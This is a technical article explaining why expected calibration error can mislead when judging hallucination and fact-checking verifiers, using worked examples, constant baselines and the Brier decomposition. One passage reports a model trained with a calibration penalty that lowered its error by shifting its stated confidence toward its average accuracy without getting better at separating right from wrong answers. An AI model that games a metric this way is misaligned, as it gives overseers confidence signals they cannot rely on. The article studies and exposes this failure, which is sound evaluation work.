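# Why expected calibration error can mislead when judging hallucination and fact-checking verifiers

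## How a verifier is scored and how expected calibration error is computed

Language models sometimes produce fluent statements that are false or that no source supports, which researchers call hallucinations. A verifier takes a statement, often written by a language model, and scores how likely it is to be factual. Developers use verifiers to decide which claims a person should check and to compare how often different models are wrong. A hallucination detector is a verifier with the opposite scoring direction, so a higher score indicates a higher risk of hallucination. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark that covers 16 detection methods, scores statements this way.

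A verifier can be bad, so it needs to be evaluated too. One common measure is expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between the scores a verifier gives and the share of statements that turn out to be factual at those scores. It runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better. Pesaranghader and Li (2026), in *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*, recommend it because a model can be confidently wrong. If a model gives the same false answer every time, measures of its uncertainty stay low and don't flag the error, but comparing its confidence with its accuracy would reveal the overconfidence.

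It is reasonable to measure calibration somewhere in the process, but expected calibration error (ECE) describes a whole test set with known answers and cannot mark any single statement as false. A low ECE is also weaker evidence of a good verifier than it looks. A verifier that gives every statement the same score can reach an ECE of zero, and a verifier's ECE can change with the number of groups the evaluator sorts its scores into.

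### Where the score comes from

Guan, Dodge and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Hallucinate, but May Excel at Fact Verification*, used ordinary language models as verifiers, and their method is a good example of how a factuality score is produced. The input is a statement and any text that precedes it. A search system retrieves evidence (ten passages of 100 words each in their Wikipedia tests). The model then receives a prompt containing the evidence, the statement and an instruction to judge whether the statement is factual.

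The verifier could stop at the model's answer. Guan and colleagues use the probabilities behind it instead. At each step a language model assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary. At the step where the answer appears, they add up the probability of the words that mean "factual" ("A", "Yes" and their variants in upper and lower case) and, separately, of the words that mean "non-factual" ("B", "No" and their variants). The factuality score is the "yes" total divided by both totals together:

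$$p = \frac{P(\text{yes words})}{P(\text{yes words}) + P(\text{no words})}$$

Suppose the "yes" words have a combined probability of 0.60, the "no" words 0.15, and the rest of the vocabulary 0.25. The score is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.15) = 0.8. Totals of 0.06 and 0.015 would also give 0.8, even though the model would then assign more than 90% of its probability to words that mean neither "yes" nor "no". When the reply contains no valid answer word, Guan and colleagues set the score to 0.5.

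The resulting score is a ratio of word probabilities that lies between 0 and 1, but the procedure doesn't guarantee that it matches the probability that the statement is factual. Checking this requires testing the verifier on statements with known labels (1 for factual, 0 for not) to see whether 80% of the statements scored 0.8 are factual.

### Calibration and discrimination

A verifier is calibrated if its scores match how often the statements are factual, so 80% of the statements it scores at 0.8 should be factual. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the same definition for classifiers in general, with the example that 80 of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8 should be correct. Calibration is a property of a collection of statements. A single statement is either factual or not, so its label alone cannot show that 0.8 was the wrong score.

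Discrimination is the ability to give factual statements higher scores than non-factual ones. The usual measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the probability that a random factual statement outscores a random non-factual one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means that every factual statement outscores every non-factual one, and 0.5 is chance level. AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the statements.

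A verifier can rank claims well without being well calibrated, and it can be well calibrated without ranking them well. In *Obtaining Well Calibrated Probabilities Using Bayesian Binning* (2015), Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht trained a support vector machine, a standard type of classifier, on simulated data with two classes. It ranked the examples correctly, with an AUROC of 1.00, but its scores were miscalibrated, with an ECE of 0.14.

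*HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of hallucination detectors, contains the opposite mismatch. Its best-calibrated method, which the paper labels SemE, had an ECE of 0.083 after a correction to its scores, and an AUROC of 0.527. The paper describes that AUROC as moderate, which is generous for a value so close to chance. A method with the label SC had a far worse ECE, 0.372, and the second-highest AUROC in the comparison, 0.638. Anyone who picked a detector from this benchmark by ECE would end up with one that barely separates hallucinations from correct output. (An AUROC of 0.638 is no triumph either.)

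### The formula and its origin

Ideally, an evaluator would take every possible score, find the share of factual statements among those with exactly that score, and average the differences. A finite test set does not allow this. If only one statement scored 0.8137, the observed frequency at 0.8137 is either 0 or 1, however good the verifier. ECE gets round the problem by grouping statements with similar scores into bins:

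$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\left| o_m - e_m \right|$$

Here M is the number of bins, N is the number of statements in the test set, and n_m is the number of statements in bin m. The observed frequency o_m is the share of statements in bin m that are factual, and e_m is the mean score of all statements in that bin.

The evaluator sorts the statements into bins and finds the absolute difference between the mean score and the observed frequency in each bin. Expected calibration error is the sum of these gaps, each weighted by its bin's share of the test set. Because the gaps are absolute, scores that are too high in one bin cannot cancel scores that are too low in another. Empty bins add nothing. A reliability diagram plots observed frequency against mean score for each bin, so the same gaps appear as vertical distances from the diagonal. Guo and colleagues point out that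 the diagram does not show how many statements each bin holds.

Equal-width bins split the range from 0 to 1 evenly, so ten bins have borders at 0.1, 0.2 and so on. Equal-mass bins each hold the same number of statements. Guo and colleagues define each bin as excluding its lower border and including its upper one. This works for their classifiers, whose confidence is never 0, but a verifier can output exactly 0, so its lowest bin has to include that value.

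ECE is older than verifiers built on language models. Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht (2014) introduced it in *Binary Classifier Calibration*, using ten bins, together with maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any one bin. They wanted to show that adjusting a classifier's scores after training can improve calibration with little loss of discrimination, so they had to report both rather than judge the classifier by ECE alone. In the 2015 paper by Naeini and colleagues, accuracy and AUROC measure discrimination, and ECE is one of three measures of calibration.

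Guo and colleagues applied the measure to neural networks with many classes, comparing the probability of the predicted class with how often the prediction was right. They used 15 equal-width bins. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 categories, a 5-layer network had an ECE of 0.049 and a 110-layer network had an ECE of 0.165, although the deeper network was more accurate. Their main table compares each network before and after various adjustments to its scores. The adjustment they favour doesn't change any predicted class, so accuracy stays fixed while ECE falls, and the lower ECE is an improvement. Two different verifiers may also differ in discrimination, so a lower ECE alone doesn't show which one is better.

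Researchers who evaluate verifiers have adopted the formula but haven't settled on a number of bins. Guan and colleagues use 20, while *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) uses 10 equal-width bins. Papers rarely justify their choice, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) complain in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*.

### Ten claims worked through

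In an invented test set of ten claims, five are factual. The base rate (the share of claims in a test set that are factual) is therefore 0.5, which makes the data balanced.

| Claim | Score | Label | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.0025 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.0025 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 1 | 0.0225 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0 | 0.7225 |
| 5 | 0.65 | 1 | 0.1225 |
| 6 | 0.65 | 0 | 0.4225 |
| 7 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.1225 |
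| 8 | 0.35 | 1 | 0.4225 |
| 9 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.0225 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.0025 |

With a cut-off at 0.5, the verifier is right about seven claims and wrong about claims 4, 6 and 8, which makes its accuracy 0.7. For ECE, the ten scores fall into six of the ten equal-width bins:

| Bin | Claims | Mean score | Observed frequency | Gap | Bin share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 2 | 0.95 | 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.010 |
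| 0.8 to 0.9 | 2 | 0.85 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.070 |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 2 | 0.65 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.030 |
| 0.3 to 0.4 | 2 | 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.030 |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.0 | 0.15 | 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.015 |
| 0.0 to 0.1 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.0 | 0.05 | 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.16. Nearly half of it comes from the bin between 0.8 and 0.9, where the verifier gave two claims a score of 0.85 and only one was factual. The gap of 0.35 in that bin is also the maximum calibration error. The scores between 0.3 and 0.4 are instead too low, since half of the claims there were factual.

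AUROC does not require bins. It compares each of the five factual claims with each of the five non-factual ones, which makes 25 pairs. A pair counts as one point if the factual claim has the higher score and half a point if the scores are tied. The non-factual scores are 0.85, 0.65, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.05.

- Claims 1 and 2, at 0.95, outscore all five non-factual claims: 5 points each, 10 together.
- Claim 3, at 0.85, ties with claim 4 and outscores the other four: 4.5 points.
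- Claim 5, at 0.65, loses to claim 4, ties with claim 6 and outscores three: 3.5 points.
- Claim 8, at 0.35, loses to claims 4 and 6, ties with claim 7 and outscores two: 2.5 points.

The total is 20.5 points, and 20.5 / 25 = 0.82. A randomly chosen factual claim from this set therefore scores higher than a randomly chosen non-factual one about 82% of the time, counting each tie as half.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between score and label:

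$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (p_i - y_i)^2$$

where p_i is the score of statement i and y_i its label. It is 0 for a verifier that gives 1 to every factual statement and 0 to every other, and 1 for a verifier that does exactly the reverse. Claim 1 contributes (0.95 − 1)² = 0.0025, and claim 4 contributes (0.85 − 0)² = 0.7225. The ten squared differences sum to 1.865, so the Brier score is 0.1865. Claim 4 alone accounts for almost two fifths of it, because squaring makes a confident mistake expensive.

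Halving every score keeps the claims in the same order, so AUROC remains 0.82. The four claims that had scored 0.85 or 0.95 now share the bin between 0.4 and 0.5, where the mean score is 0.45 and three of the four are factual. Overall, ECE rises from 0.16 to 0.23 and the Brier score to about 0.234. Accuracy at the old cut-off drops to 0.5, since every score is now below it. Turning the verifier into a hallucination detector, by using 1 minus the old score and swapping the labels, does not change ECE, AUROC or the Brier score.

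Good verifiers do much better than the invented one. In tests by Guan and colleagues, FLAN-T5, a language model with 11 billion parameters, had an ECE of 0.031 and an AUROC of 0.982 on claims from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset based on Wikipedia, when it was given retrieved evidence. On FM2, a dataset of claims that players of a game wrote to be hard to judge, its ECE was 0.082 and its AUROC was 0.895. Both measures were worse on the harder data. When they agree like this, researchers may be tempted to report only one.

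### What a calibrated score is good for

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense argue for calibration by comparing two models that are each right 90% of the time. They say the model whose confidence tracks its correctness is more useful because its errors do not look identical to its correct answers. That benefit depends on discrimination too, since a model with the same accuracy that gave every answer a confidence of 0.9 would be calibrated, but its errors would look identical to its correct answers. Calibration itself puts the score on a scale that lets a user include it in a calculation.

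A well-calibrated verifier can estimate the probability of a mistake, which is more informative than the word "factual" alone (Guan and colleagues). Suppose an editor pays $2 to have a claim checked and loses $10 for each false claim that gets into print. If the score p is the probability that a claim is true, printing it unchecked costs $10 × (1 − p) on average, so checking is worthwhile when p is below 0.8. With only verdicts, the editor can't distinguish a claim at 0.55 from one at 0.95 and has to check both or neither.

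How well the rule works depends on how accurate the scores are. In the ten-claim example, the editor follows the rule and prints claims 1 to 4 unchecked. The editor expects to lose 1.5 on each of the two claims scored 0.85, which is less than a check costs. One of the two was false, so the actual loss averaged 5, and checking both would have cost less. Two claims are weak evidence, but if the same gap persisted over thousands of statements, the editor would keep printing claims that were worth checking and couldn't tell from the scores alone.

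## The verifier that always answers 0.5

A verifier that gives every claim a score of 0.5 gives an editor no basis for treating one claim differently from another. Yet such a verifier has an ECE of 0 on perfectly balanced data, as Guan and colleagues point out without proof in the appendix where they define their measures. A short proof shows that the problem doesn't depend on the number 0.5 or on balanced data.

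### Why its error is zero

A constant verifier gives every statement the same score. Call that score c and the base rate b. With equal-width bins, all N statements fall into one bin and the other bins stay empty. The mean score in the occupied bin is c. The observed frequency there is the share of factual statements in the whole test set, which is b. The bin holds all the statements, so its weight is 1:

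$$\mathrm{ECE} = \frac{N}{N}\,|b - c| = |b - c|$$

If c and b are both 0.5, the result is 0. The number of bins has dropped out, so the result is the same with 10 bins or with the 20 that Guan and colleagues use. (Equal-mass bins also give it, provided the evaluator keeps tied scores together.)

A constant answer can also have an ECE of 0 on an unbalanced test set. If 90% of the statements are factual, a verifier that always answers 0.9 has an ECE of 0. A developer can find the right constant by counting labels in a sample of similar statements, and on a balanced benchmark it is already known to be 0.5. A perfect verifier, which gives 1 to every factual statement and 0 to every other, has the same ECE, because 0 is the lowest possible value.

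In the ten-claim example, a verifier that always answers 0.5 puts all ten claims into one bin. The mean score in that bin is 0.5 and five of the ten claims are factual, so ECE is 0. All 25 pairs of a factual and a non-factual claim are ties worth half a point each, so AUROC is 12.5 / 25 = 0.5. Every squared difference is 0.25, so the Brier score is also 0.25. The original verifier had an ECE of 0.16, an AUROC of 0.82 and a Brier score of 0.1865. The constant verifier is therefore better by ECE but worse by the other two measures.

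Guan and colleagues measure accuracy by counting a prediction as correct when the score and the label lie on the same side of 0.5, but a score of exactly 0.5 lies on neither side. If the verifier always answers 0.501 instead, it classifies every claim as factual and gets about half of them right.

A small change to the scores can also make ECE much worse while making the verifier much better. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) shows that ECE can jump when a predictor that gives 1/2 to each of two inputs has its scores moved slightly apart. The same happens with the ten claims if a verifier gives 0.51 to each factual claim and 0.49 to each non-factual one. It sorts the claims without a mistake, so its AUROC and accuracy are both 1. But all the claims scored 0.51 are factual and none of those scored 0.49 are, which leaves a gap of 0.49 in both bins and an ECE of 0.49.

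Those scores are miscalibrated, as their ECE indicates. Anyone who read 0.51 as a probability would be far too unsure of the claim. But a developer with some labelled claims could fix the scores by replacing 0.51 with a number near 1 and 0.49 with a number near 0. Replacing the constant verifier's 0.5 wouldn't help separate true claims from false ones, because every claim would still get the same score.

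### The constant verifier on published test sets

Several of the test sets that Guan and colleagues use are close to perfectly balanced between factual and non-factual statements. The researchers wanted to find out whether language models could judge statements reliably despite often writing false ones. They took existing fact-checking datasets, kept only the statements that the datasets' own evidence supports or refutes, and labelled the supported ones factual and the refuted ones non-factual.

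The statements in FEVER come from crowd workers who altered or negated sentences from Wikipedia, those in FM2 from a game, and those in BoolQ-FV from search-engine queries rewritten as claims. For PubMedQA, Guan and colleagues had ChatGPT turn yes-or-no questions about biomedical papers into statements. SciFact contains scientific claims based on sentences that cite other papers. The verifiers received retrieved passages for the three Wikipedia datasets and the evidence supplied with the dataset, which the paper calls golden evidence, for the two scientific ones.

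The table compares the results of FLAN-T5, the best verifier overall, with those of a constant 0.5. The constant's values are not in the paper, but they can be calculated from the paper's class counts with the formula |b − 0.5|.

| Dataset | Factual statements | Base rate | ECE of constant 0.5 | ECE of FLAN-T5 | AUROC of FLAN-T5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 517 of 1,000 | 0.517 | 0.017 | 0.031 | 0.982 |
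| FM2 | 681 of 1,380 | 0.493 | 0.0065 | 0.082 | 0.895 |
| SciFact | 101 of 191 | 0.529 | 0.029 | 0.111 | 0.953 |
| PubMedQA | 276 of 445 | 0.620 | 0.120 | 0.126 | 0.846 |
| BoolQ-FV | 433 of 613 | 0.706 | 0.206 | 0.102 | 0.947 |

The constant verifier has a lower ECE than FLAN-T5 on four of the five datasets. The difference on PubMedQA is too small to matter, but on FM2 the constant verifier's ECE is less than a tenth of FLAN-T5's. FLAN-T5 has the higher ECE on SciFact even though its developers included that dataset in its training. On FEVER and FM2, no verifier in the paper has a lower ECE than the constant one, regardless of the evidence it received.

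BoolQ-FV is the exception because 71% of its claims are factual. A constant 0.7 would have an ECE of about 0.006 there, well below FLAN-T5's. Even a constant 0.5, with an ECE of 0.206, does better than FLAN-T5, GPT3.5 and ChatGPT do without evidence. Their ECEs are between 0.271 and 0.328, although their AUROCs of 0.656 to 0.697 show that they can at least partly distinguish factual claims from non-factual ones. A constant 0.5 does far worse on the paper's two much more lopsided datasets, XsumFaith and SummEval.

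A constant 0.5 also has a lower ECE than some useful verifiers on text that language models wrote. Guan and colleagues had four models write short paragraphs about Wikipedia topics, and human annotators found support for 155 of the 568 sentences. A constant 0.5 would have an ECE of 0.227 on all 568. GPT3.5 with retrieved evidence had an ECE of 0.414, despite an AUROC of 0.877. Its scores were much too high on average, which is a real fault, but an editor could still use them to decide which sentences to check first.

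Better evidence can also improve a verifier but worsen its ECE. When Guan and colleagues replaced the retrieved passages for FM2 with golden evidence, FLAN-T5's accuracy rose from 0.820 to 0.873 and its AUROC from 0.895 to 0.961, but its ECE also rose, from 0.082 to 0.097. A developer choosing between the two set-ups by ECE would keep the retrieved passages.

### Why the paper's own baseline looks bad

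Guan and colleagues include a constant verifier in their results, in a row labelled "Constant". It always predicts 1, so its ECE is 1 − b, which is 0.483 on FEVER, 0.506 on FM2 and 0.294 on BoolQ-FV. These values are much higher than FLAN-T5's, so a reader who skipped the appendix could reasonably conclude that ECE detects a verifier that ignores its input.

The row has a high ECE because of the constant chosen. On balanced data, 0 and 1 are the constants furthest from the base rate, and each gives an ECE of about 0.5. Changing the constant from 1 to 0.5 lowers ECE on FEVER from 0.483 to 0.017 but adds no information about any claim. AUROC is 0.5 in both cases.

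Always predicting 1 is a sensible baseline for accuracy because it shows how often an editor would be right by trusting every claim. For ECE, a better baseline is always predicting the base rate. That would have put an ECE of 0 at the top of each table and made it obvious that a verifier can get a perfect score without telling true claims from false ones.

In the *HalluScan* benchmark, the NLI method uses a model that judges whether one text follows from another. 74% of its scores fall between 0.9 and 1.0, whether or not the output is a hallucination, and its ECE is 0.368. SemE has the lowest ECE in the benchmark but ranks below NLI by AUROC.

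### When a model does not answer

Guan and colleagues also assign a score of 0.5 to replies with no valid answer word. This is a reasonable way to record a missing verdict, but a model that never gave a valid answer would get 0.5 for every claim, like the constant verifier, and so have an ECE of 0.0065 on FM2.

Occasional failures can lower ECE too. Suppose the verifier in the ten-claim example fails to answer on claims 1, 2, 9 and 10, the ones it had judged correctly and with the most confidence, and each now gets 0.5. Two of the four are factual, so their bin has no gap. The remaining bins contribute 0.070, 0.030 and 0.030, and ECE falls from 0.16 to 0.13.

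The verifier can no longer distinguish factual claims from non-factual ones. The six claims it still scores form three pairs, each with one factual and one non-factual claim that receive the same score. AUROC drops from 0.82 to 0.5, and the Brier score rises from 0.1865 to 0.2835. An evaluator who looked only at ECE would mistake the failures for an improvement. Reporting the share of missing answers would reveal the problem, as would recomputing each measure on the answered claims alone.

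### A language model that comes close

Nobody would deploy a verifier that visibly returned 0.5 every time, but a near-constant verifier is harder to spot. Guan and colleagues probably tested one in their paper's appendix, which covers several further models. These include LLaMA 7B, a language model from Meta with 7 billion parameters, and Alpaca 7B, a version of it with extra training on following instructions. The models date from 2023 or earlier, so their results are little guide to what verifiers can do now, but they make a good worked example. The table gives their results on FM2, with the constant verifier added for comparison.

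| Verifier | ECE, no evidence | AUROC, no evidence | ECE, retrieved | AUROC, retrieved | ECE, golden | AUROC, golden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.067 | 0.494 | 0.477 | 0.450 | 0.064 | 0.558 |
| Alpaca 7B | 0.199 | 0.544 | 0.453 | 0.462 | 0.467 | 0.739 |
| FLAN-T5 11B | 0.157 | 0.663 | 0.082 | 0.895 | 0.097 | 0.961 |
| InstructGPT | 0.264 | 0.629 | 0.150 | 0.815 | 0.080 | 0.926 |
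| GPT3.5 | 0.414 | 0.615 | 0.210 | 0.828 | 0.121 | 0.932 |
| ChatGPT | 0.335 | 0.665 | 0.214 | 0.786 | 0.116 | 0.884 |
| Constant 0.5 | 0.0065 | 0.5 | 0.0065 | 0.5 | 0.0065 | 0.5 |

Without evidence, LLaMA 7B has the lowest ECE of the six models and the lowest AUROC. The same is true with golden evidence, where FLAN-T5 separates factual from non-factual claims almost perfectly and still has the higher ECE. Guan and colleagues describe LLaMA 7B as performing like random guessing on FM2 in every setting. (ChatGPT's ECE may flatter LLaMA 7B by comparison, because Guan and colleagues had no access to ChatGPT's probabilities and scored its answers as 1 or 0.)

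LLaMA 7B discriminates no better than chance with or without retrieved evidence, but its ECE is about seven times as high with evidence, at 0.477. Its accuracy with evidence is 0.494, exactly what it would have got by calling every claim factual. The retrieved passages probably pushed its scores towards 1, so that it resembled the paper's "Constant" row instead of a verifier that always answers 0.5.

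Guan and colleagues do not publish the distribution of LLaMA 7B's scores, so this explanation is an inference, but the reported figures limit where the mean score can lie. For any verifier, the weighted gaps between mean score and observed frequency, added with their signs, equal the overall mean score minus the base rate. ECE adds the absolute values of those gaps, so it is at least as large as the distance between the mean score and the base rate. For LLaMA 7B without evidence, this puts the mean score between about 0.43 and 0.56.

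Scores mostly close to 0.5 fit LLaMA 7B's low ECE and its AUROC of 0.494 much better than a mixture of very high and very low scores with the same mean. If half the claims had scored 0.9 and the other half 0.1, a low ECE would require about 90% of the first group and 10% of the second to be factual, which would put AUROC far above 0.494. The model may have assigned similar probabilities to "yes" and "no", or it may often have given no valid answer and received 0.5 by default. The published results can't distinguish between these explanations.

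### The same pattern in newer models

*Truth in Contrast* (Srey, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with the Qwen and Gemma families of open models. It used 48,680 true and false statements in eight languages, with every statement translated into each language, so differences between languages can't come from a different mix of facts or a different base rate.

The method measures the probability a model assigns to a claim after a prompt that announces a factual statement, and again after a prompt that announces a non-factual one. It converts the difference between the two log probabilities to a score between 0 and 1, with a difference of zero becoming 0.5. If the model can't distinguish true claims from false ones, the two probabilities should be similar and the score should be near 0.5. On balanced data, where half the claims are true, such scores give a low ECE even though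 they are uninformative.

| Language | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.158 | 0.778 | 0.231 |
| Hindi | 0.060 | 0.581 | 0.248 |
| Thai | 0.064 | 0.601 | 0.246 |

These are averages over many models. The method works best in Hindi and worst in English by ECE, but AUROC reverses the order. Srey and colleagues point out that the Brier scores for Hindi and Thai are close to the 0.25 of a constant predictor, and they attribute the low ECE partly to scores bunching together. Another experiment supports this explanation. When they changed the share of non-factual claims without giving the method this information, its ECE rose to about 0.4 in the most extreme case. A verifier that always outputs 0.5 would also have an ECE of 0.4 on data with a base rate of 0.1 or 0.9.

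This also affects the paper's main comparison. Averaged over all eight languages, the new method has the lowest ECE of those tested, 0.115, ahead of 0.129 for a simpler method based on the probability of the statement alone. Without Hindi and Thai, the simpler method has the lower ECE, 0.114 against 0.133. The new method therefore owes its lead to the two languages in which its scores are least informative. The simpler method also discriminates poorly, with an average AUROC of 0.567. Srey and colleagues acknowledge where their method's advantage comes from and advise against reading ECE without the other two measures.

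### Restatements of the warning

Replacing ECE with another calibration measure doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) compares a forecaster who honestly reports the probability of each event with one who ignores the available information and always predicts the base rate. In its opening example, the base-rate forecaster's ECE is no larger than sampling error, while the honest forecaster's is at least 1/3. The paper finds that predicting the base rate also gives a lower error than honest reporting on the other calibration measures known at the time, and proposes a new measure in response.

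Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) give the same warning in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, which studies models that state how confident they are in their own answers. The share of correct answers takes the place of the base rate in this setting, so a model that always states this share as its confidence has zero ECE. Wang and colleagues cite Eusebi, Herzog and colleagues (2026), *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories*, for the example.

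They also observed something close to it when they trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model, with a reward for correct answers and a penalty for the squared difference between its stated confidence and the outcome. ECE fell, but AUROC did not rise. The model kept using a few high confidence values and shifted between them until its average confidence roughly matched its accuracy, but it did not get better at giving wrong answers lower confidence than correct ones.

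*Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) warns that uniformly high confidence also gives a deceptively low ECE when a model is usually right. For instance, if 95% of a model's answers are correct, a constant confidence of 0.99 has an ECE of only 0.04. The paper reports ECE anyway, on the grounds that it is easy to interpret and that earlier work used it as a standard baseline.

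## Stated confidence against agreement between sampled answers

A language model can state its confidence in an answer with almost no extra computation. Asking it the same question ten times and checking whether the answers agree takes about ten times as much computation. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compared these two signals, and a third based on the model's internal activity, as ways of telling right answers from wrong ones. Stated confidence had the lowest ECE of the three but carried the least information about which answers were right.

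In this comparison, each signal serves as a verifier, and the statements it scores are the models' own answers. A correct answer counts as factual, so the base rate is the share of questions the models answered correctly.

### Three signals from five small models

The study is a preprint from October 2026. Its authors registered five hypotheses before running it. Two turned out false, one was partly supported, one was unsupported, and one could not be tested. The study uses five models from the Qwen2.5 family, with between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters. The questions come in six tiers, some testing factual recall (from the datasets PopQA and SimpleQA) and others multi-step mathematics (from GSM8K and MATH). This gives 30 combinations of model and tier, or cells, each with 500 questions, of which 100 are for testing.

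Slightly different prompt templates produced stated confidence scores that barely correlated with one another. The 7-billion-parameter model without instruction training gave essentially two values, so Ghosh and colleagues excluded its stated confidence.

Agreement was measured by sampling ten answers to each question, grouping those that mean the same thing, and calculating semantic entropy, which measures how widely the answers spread across the groups. If all ten fall into one group, the entropy is zero. The method assumes that a model gives consistent answers when it has learned the fact and varied ones when it is guessing. It fails when a model makes the same mistake in all ten answers, because the entropy is then also zero.

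The third signal is a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's hidden states (the numbers it computes internally) as input. The researchers trained the probe to predict whether the sampled answers would disagree, so it learned about correctness only indirectly. It may also have learned mostly from the wording of the questions, since it did no better than a classifier given only the words in the prompt in 9 of the 11 factual-recall cells where they compared the two.

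The researchers calibrated each signal's scores separately within each cell, then pooled the questions for which they had all three signals. That left 842 questions from nine or ten of the 30 cells. The base rate was 0.2815, which corresponds to 237 correct answers. (It may be slightly too low, because the automatic grader rejected some correct answers in mathematics.)

The pooled ECEs were 0.0356 for stated confidence, 0.0368 for the probe and 0.0427 for agreement. The difference between the best and the worst is not statistically significant. All three are also close to what chance alone would produce. If a perfectly calibrated signal spread 842 such questions evenly over eight bins, random variation in the observed frequencies would give an ECE of roughly 0.03. Judging by ECE, a developer would have no reason to sample ten answers.

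### Splitting the Brier score

The Brier score reflects both calibration and how well the scores sort the statements, which ECE leaves out. The Murphy decomposition, which Allan Murphy published in a meteorology journal in 1973, separates these two parts.

Suppose that all statements in a bin have the same score e, and that a share o of them are factual. Each factual statement has a squared difference of (1 − e)², and each non-factual one has a squared difference of e². The mean for the bin is therefore

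$$o(1-e)^2 + (1-o)e^2 = (e-o)^2 + o(1-o)$$

The term (e − o)² is the squared gap between score and frequency, which better calibration would remove. The term o(1 − o) remains even when the score equals the frequency, because the bin still mixes factual and non-factual statements. It is 0 when a bin contains only one kind and 0.25 when it contains equal numbers of both.

To get the score for the whole test set, average both terms over the bins, weighting each bin by its share of the statements. The weighted average of o is the base rate b, so the average of o² is b² plus the spread of the bin frequencies around b. Substituting this into the second term gives

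$$\mathrm{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_{m}\frac{n_m}{N}(e_m-o_m)^2}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\sum_{m}\frac{n_m}{N}(o_m-b)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{b(1-b)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

*An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (2026) derives the same result in two lines using the law of total variance. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) extends the result to all proper scores, which are measures on which forecasters do best, on average, by reporting their honest probabilities.

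Despite the name, a lower reliability value is better. Reliability uses the same gaps as ECE but squares them, so one large gap counts more than several small ones. Resolution measures how far the observed frequencies in the bins spread around the base rate, and higher is better. Uncertainty depends only on the test set, so two verifiers tested on the same statements can differ in Brier score only through reliability and resolution.

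In the ten-claim example, the squared gaps give a reliability of 0.0365. The three bins where half the claims are factual add nothing to resolution, and the other three, where the claims are all factual or all non-factual, together add 0.10. Uncertainty is 0.25. Reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty is 0.0365 − 0.10 + 0.25 = 0.1865, which equals the Brier score calculated directly from the ten squared differences.

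A verifier that always answers 0.5 on the same claims has a reliability of 0, a resolution of 0 and a Brier score of 0.25. A verifier that always answers the base rate has a Brier score equal to the uncertainty term. Any other verifier has a lower Brier score than this only if its resolution is larger than its reliability term, and ECE does not measure resolution.

### The decomposition applied to 842 answers

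With a base rate of 0.2815, uncertainty is 0.2815 × 0.7185 = 0.2023. The table compares the published results with a constant verifier that scores every answer 0.2815. The constant verifier's values and the reliability column come from the formulas, with reliability = Brier score − uncertainty + resolution.

| Signal | ECE | Reliability (calculated) | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
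| Stated confidence | 0.0356 | 0.0006 | 0.0316 | 0.1713 |
| Probe | 0.0368 | 0.0016 | 0.0515 | 0.1524 |
| Agreement | 0.0427 | 0.0079 | 0.0637 | 0.1465 |
| Constant 0.2815 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2023 |

ECE ranks the four rows in exactly the reverse order of the Brier score, with the constant verifier first by ECE and agreement first by Brier score. Agreement has about twice the resolution of stated confidence. This 0.0321 gain in resolution outweighs the 0.0073 loss in reliability, so its Brier score is 0.0248 better.

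The reliability calculated for stated confidence, 0.0006, is slightly too small to be right. The average of the squared gaps can't be smaller than the square of the average gap, which is the ECE, and 0.0356 squared is about 0.0013. If the published ECE and resolution use the same bins, the three terms therefore combine to a value that differs from the Brier score by at least 0.0007.

A discrepancy of this size is normal, because the derivation assumed that all scores in a bin are equal, but real scores vary within bins. Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe (2008), in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*, showed that the exact formula needs two more terms, one for how much the scores vary within each bin and one for how closely that variation follows the outcomes. They tested this on 4,928 forecasts of whether the sea surface would be warmer than usual, and the three-term sum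 exceeded the true Brier score by up to 25% when they used very few bins. The error of 0.0007 here is tiny compared with the 0.0321 difference in resolution between agreement and stated confidence.

The components are also estimates from a limited sample. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) derives approximate formulas for how much they vary between samples. This variation matters more for the small differences in reliability than for the ranking by resolution.

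### Why stated confidence has the lowest error

After calibration, stated confidence clusters near the base rate, and in eight of nine cells it never exceeds 0.5. Ghosh and colleagues compare it to a forecaster who always predicts the historical average. A developer who accepted only answers with a stated confidence above 0.5 would reject every answer in those eight cells, even those on which all ten samples agreed.

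Agreement between sampled answers gives some answers high scores and others low ones, so its scores can be further from the observed frequencies than stated confidence is. ECE measures that gap but not how well the scores separate correct answers from incorrect ones.

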